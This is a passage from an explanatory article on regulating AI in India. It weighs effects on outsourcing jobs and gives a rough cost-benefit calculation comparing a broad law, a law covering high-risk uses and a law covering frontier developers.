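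The Bank also warned that countries dependent on outsourcing face pressure as AI automates call-centre and back-office work, IANS reported. Krishnan expects new kinds of jobs to outweigh the losses, mainly through retraining. Even if he is right, some call-centre workers may earn less in their next job.

The Indian data is mixed. Growth in the IT industry's employee costs fell from 19% in 2022–23 to 5% in 2024–25, according to Outlook Business' *How AI's Productivity Boom Could Trigger a Consumption Crisis in India*. AI may explain only part of this, since 2022–23 followed a hiring boom. Meanwhile, employment at the offices foreign companies run in India for their own technology and business work grew from 1.9 million to 2.36 million in 2025.

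An AI law would probably affect these jobs very little. The main Indian proposals deal with safety, discrimination and accountability, not layoffs. A law that slowed AI adoption inside India wouldn't stop an American bank from replacing its call centre in Gurugram with a chatbot, because the bank would make that decision in New York. Such a law might even lead to job losses if Indian outsourcing firms fell behind foreign competitors.

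The Economic Survey proposed a council that would matter more to workers. It would set the pace of AI adoption, assess the effect on jobs in advance, and sort AI uses into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer". MeitY gave its AI Governance and Economic Group a similar sorting task in April. If the group's decisions became binding, they could protect some workers for a while, but the Survey warned that delaying adoption to save jobs could trap firms in low productivity.

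### A rough calculation

A simple formula helps to show what matters most:

**Net benefit = harm avoided − compliance cost − value of adoption delayed**

The most important number is the cost of delay. If a law delayed all AI adoption by one month, India would lose about ₹150 billion of output a year, or 0.04%. This assumes that annual output is ₹400 trillion, a round figure, and that AI adds 0.45 percentage points a year to growth, the middle of the World Bank's range. The loss would be smaller at first, since the gains from AI take years to arrive.

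The table compares three laws, in billions of rupees a year. Apart from the growth estimate, the inputs are mostly assumptions:

| | Broad law | High-risk uses only | Frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI's gains affected | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| Delay | 3 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| Value of adoption delayed | 450 | 90 | 15 |
| Compliance cost | 100 (1 million firms at ₹100,000) | 20 (20,000 systems at ₹1 million) | 1 (10 developers at ₹100 million) |
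| Harm avoided | 200 | 150 | 15 |
| **Net benefit** | **−350** | **+40** | **−1** |

The three-month delay is similar to the "few months" NPCI expected to spend on safeguards for agent payments. The ₹1 million per high-risk system is close to the low end of the European Commission's estimate. The harm avoided is the least certain input, because AI's share of the ₹198 billion in reported cyber fraud is unknown and there is no total for wrong diagnoses or unfair loan refusals. The table is based on the assumption that most of the preventable harm comes from high-risk uses.

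The estimate for the frontier law starts from Amodei's warning of a cyberattack that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If such an attack did $300 billion of damage, 5% of it in India, and the law cut the annual chance of an attack by one percentage point, the law would save India about ₹15 billion a year on average. One percentage point is a generous assumption for an Indian law acting alone.

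**The broad law's result depends mainly on how long it delays adoption.** With the other inputs unchanged, the law would break even with a 20-day delay. If clear rules increased trust and brought adoption forward by a month, the law would yield a gain of ₹250 billion instead of a loss of ₹350 billion. The result also depends on the growth estimate. With a three-month delay, the law would break even at the bottom of the World Bank's range and lose ₹700 billion a year at the top.

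The law for high-risk uses is less sensitive to delay, and would remain worthwhile until the delay exceeded about four months. It would do better than the broad law because it would not regulate harmless tools. IANS reported that an AI weather forecasting system in Telangana saved some small farmers up to $560 each. If paperwork delayed a similar tool past the sowing season, farmers would lose a year's benefit, and the paperwork would prevent very little harm.

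**Whether the frontier law is worth its cost depends on how much it reduces risk.** The law roughly breaks even on cyberattacks alone, but the table leaves out human extinction. If a life is worth ₹10 million, a deliberately low assumption, the lives of 1.4 billion Indians are worth ₹14,000 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of extinction by about one in 900,000 would then cover the law's entire cost, which is only ₹16 billion. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that India can't influence it, will reasonably reject this argument.

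On these assumptions, regulating both high-risk uses and frontier developers would cost about ₹126 billion a year, less than a quarter of the cost of the broad law. The objection that regulation would slow India's growth is therefore fairly strong against a law covering every AI tool, but much weaker against a narrow one.

The calculation also suggests that drafters should worry more about delays than fees. Requiring a ₹2 million self-assessment for every high-risk system, with no delay, would cost ₹40 billion a year in total, while requiring a free government certificate that took six months would cost ₹180 billion.
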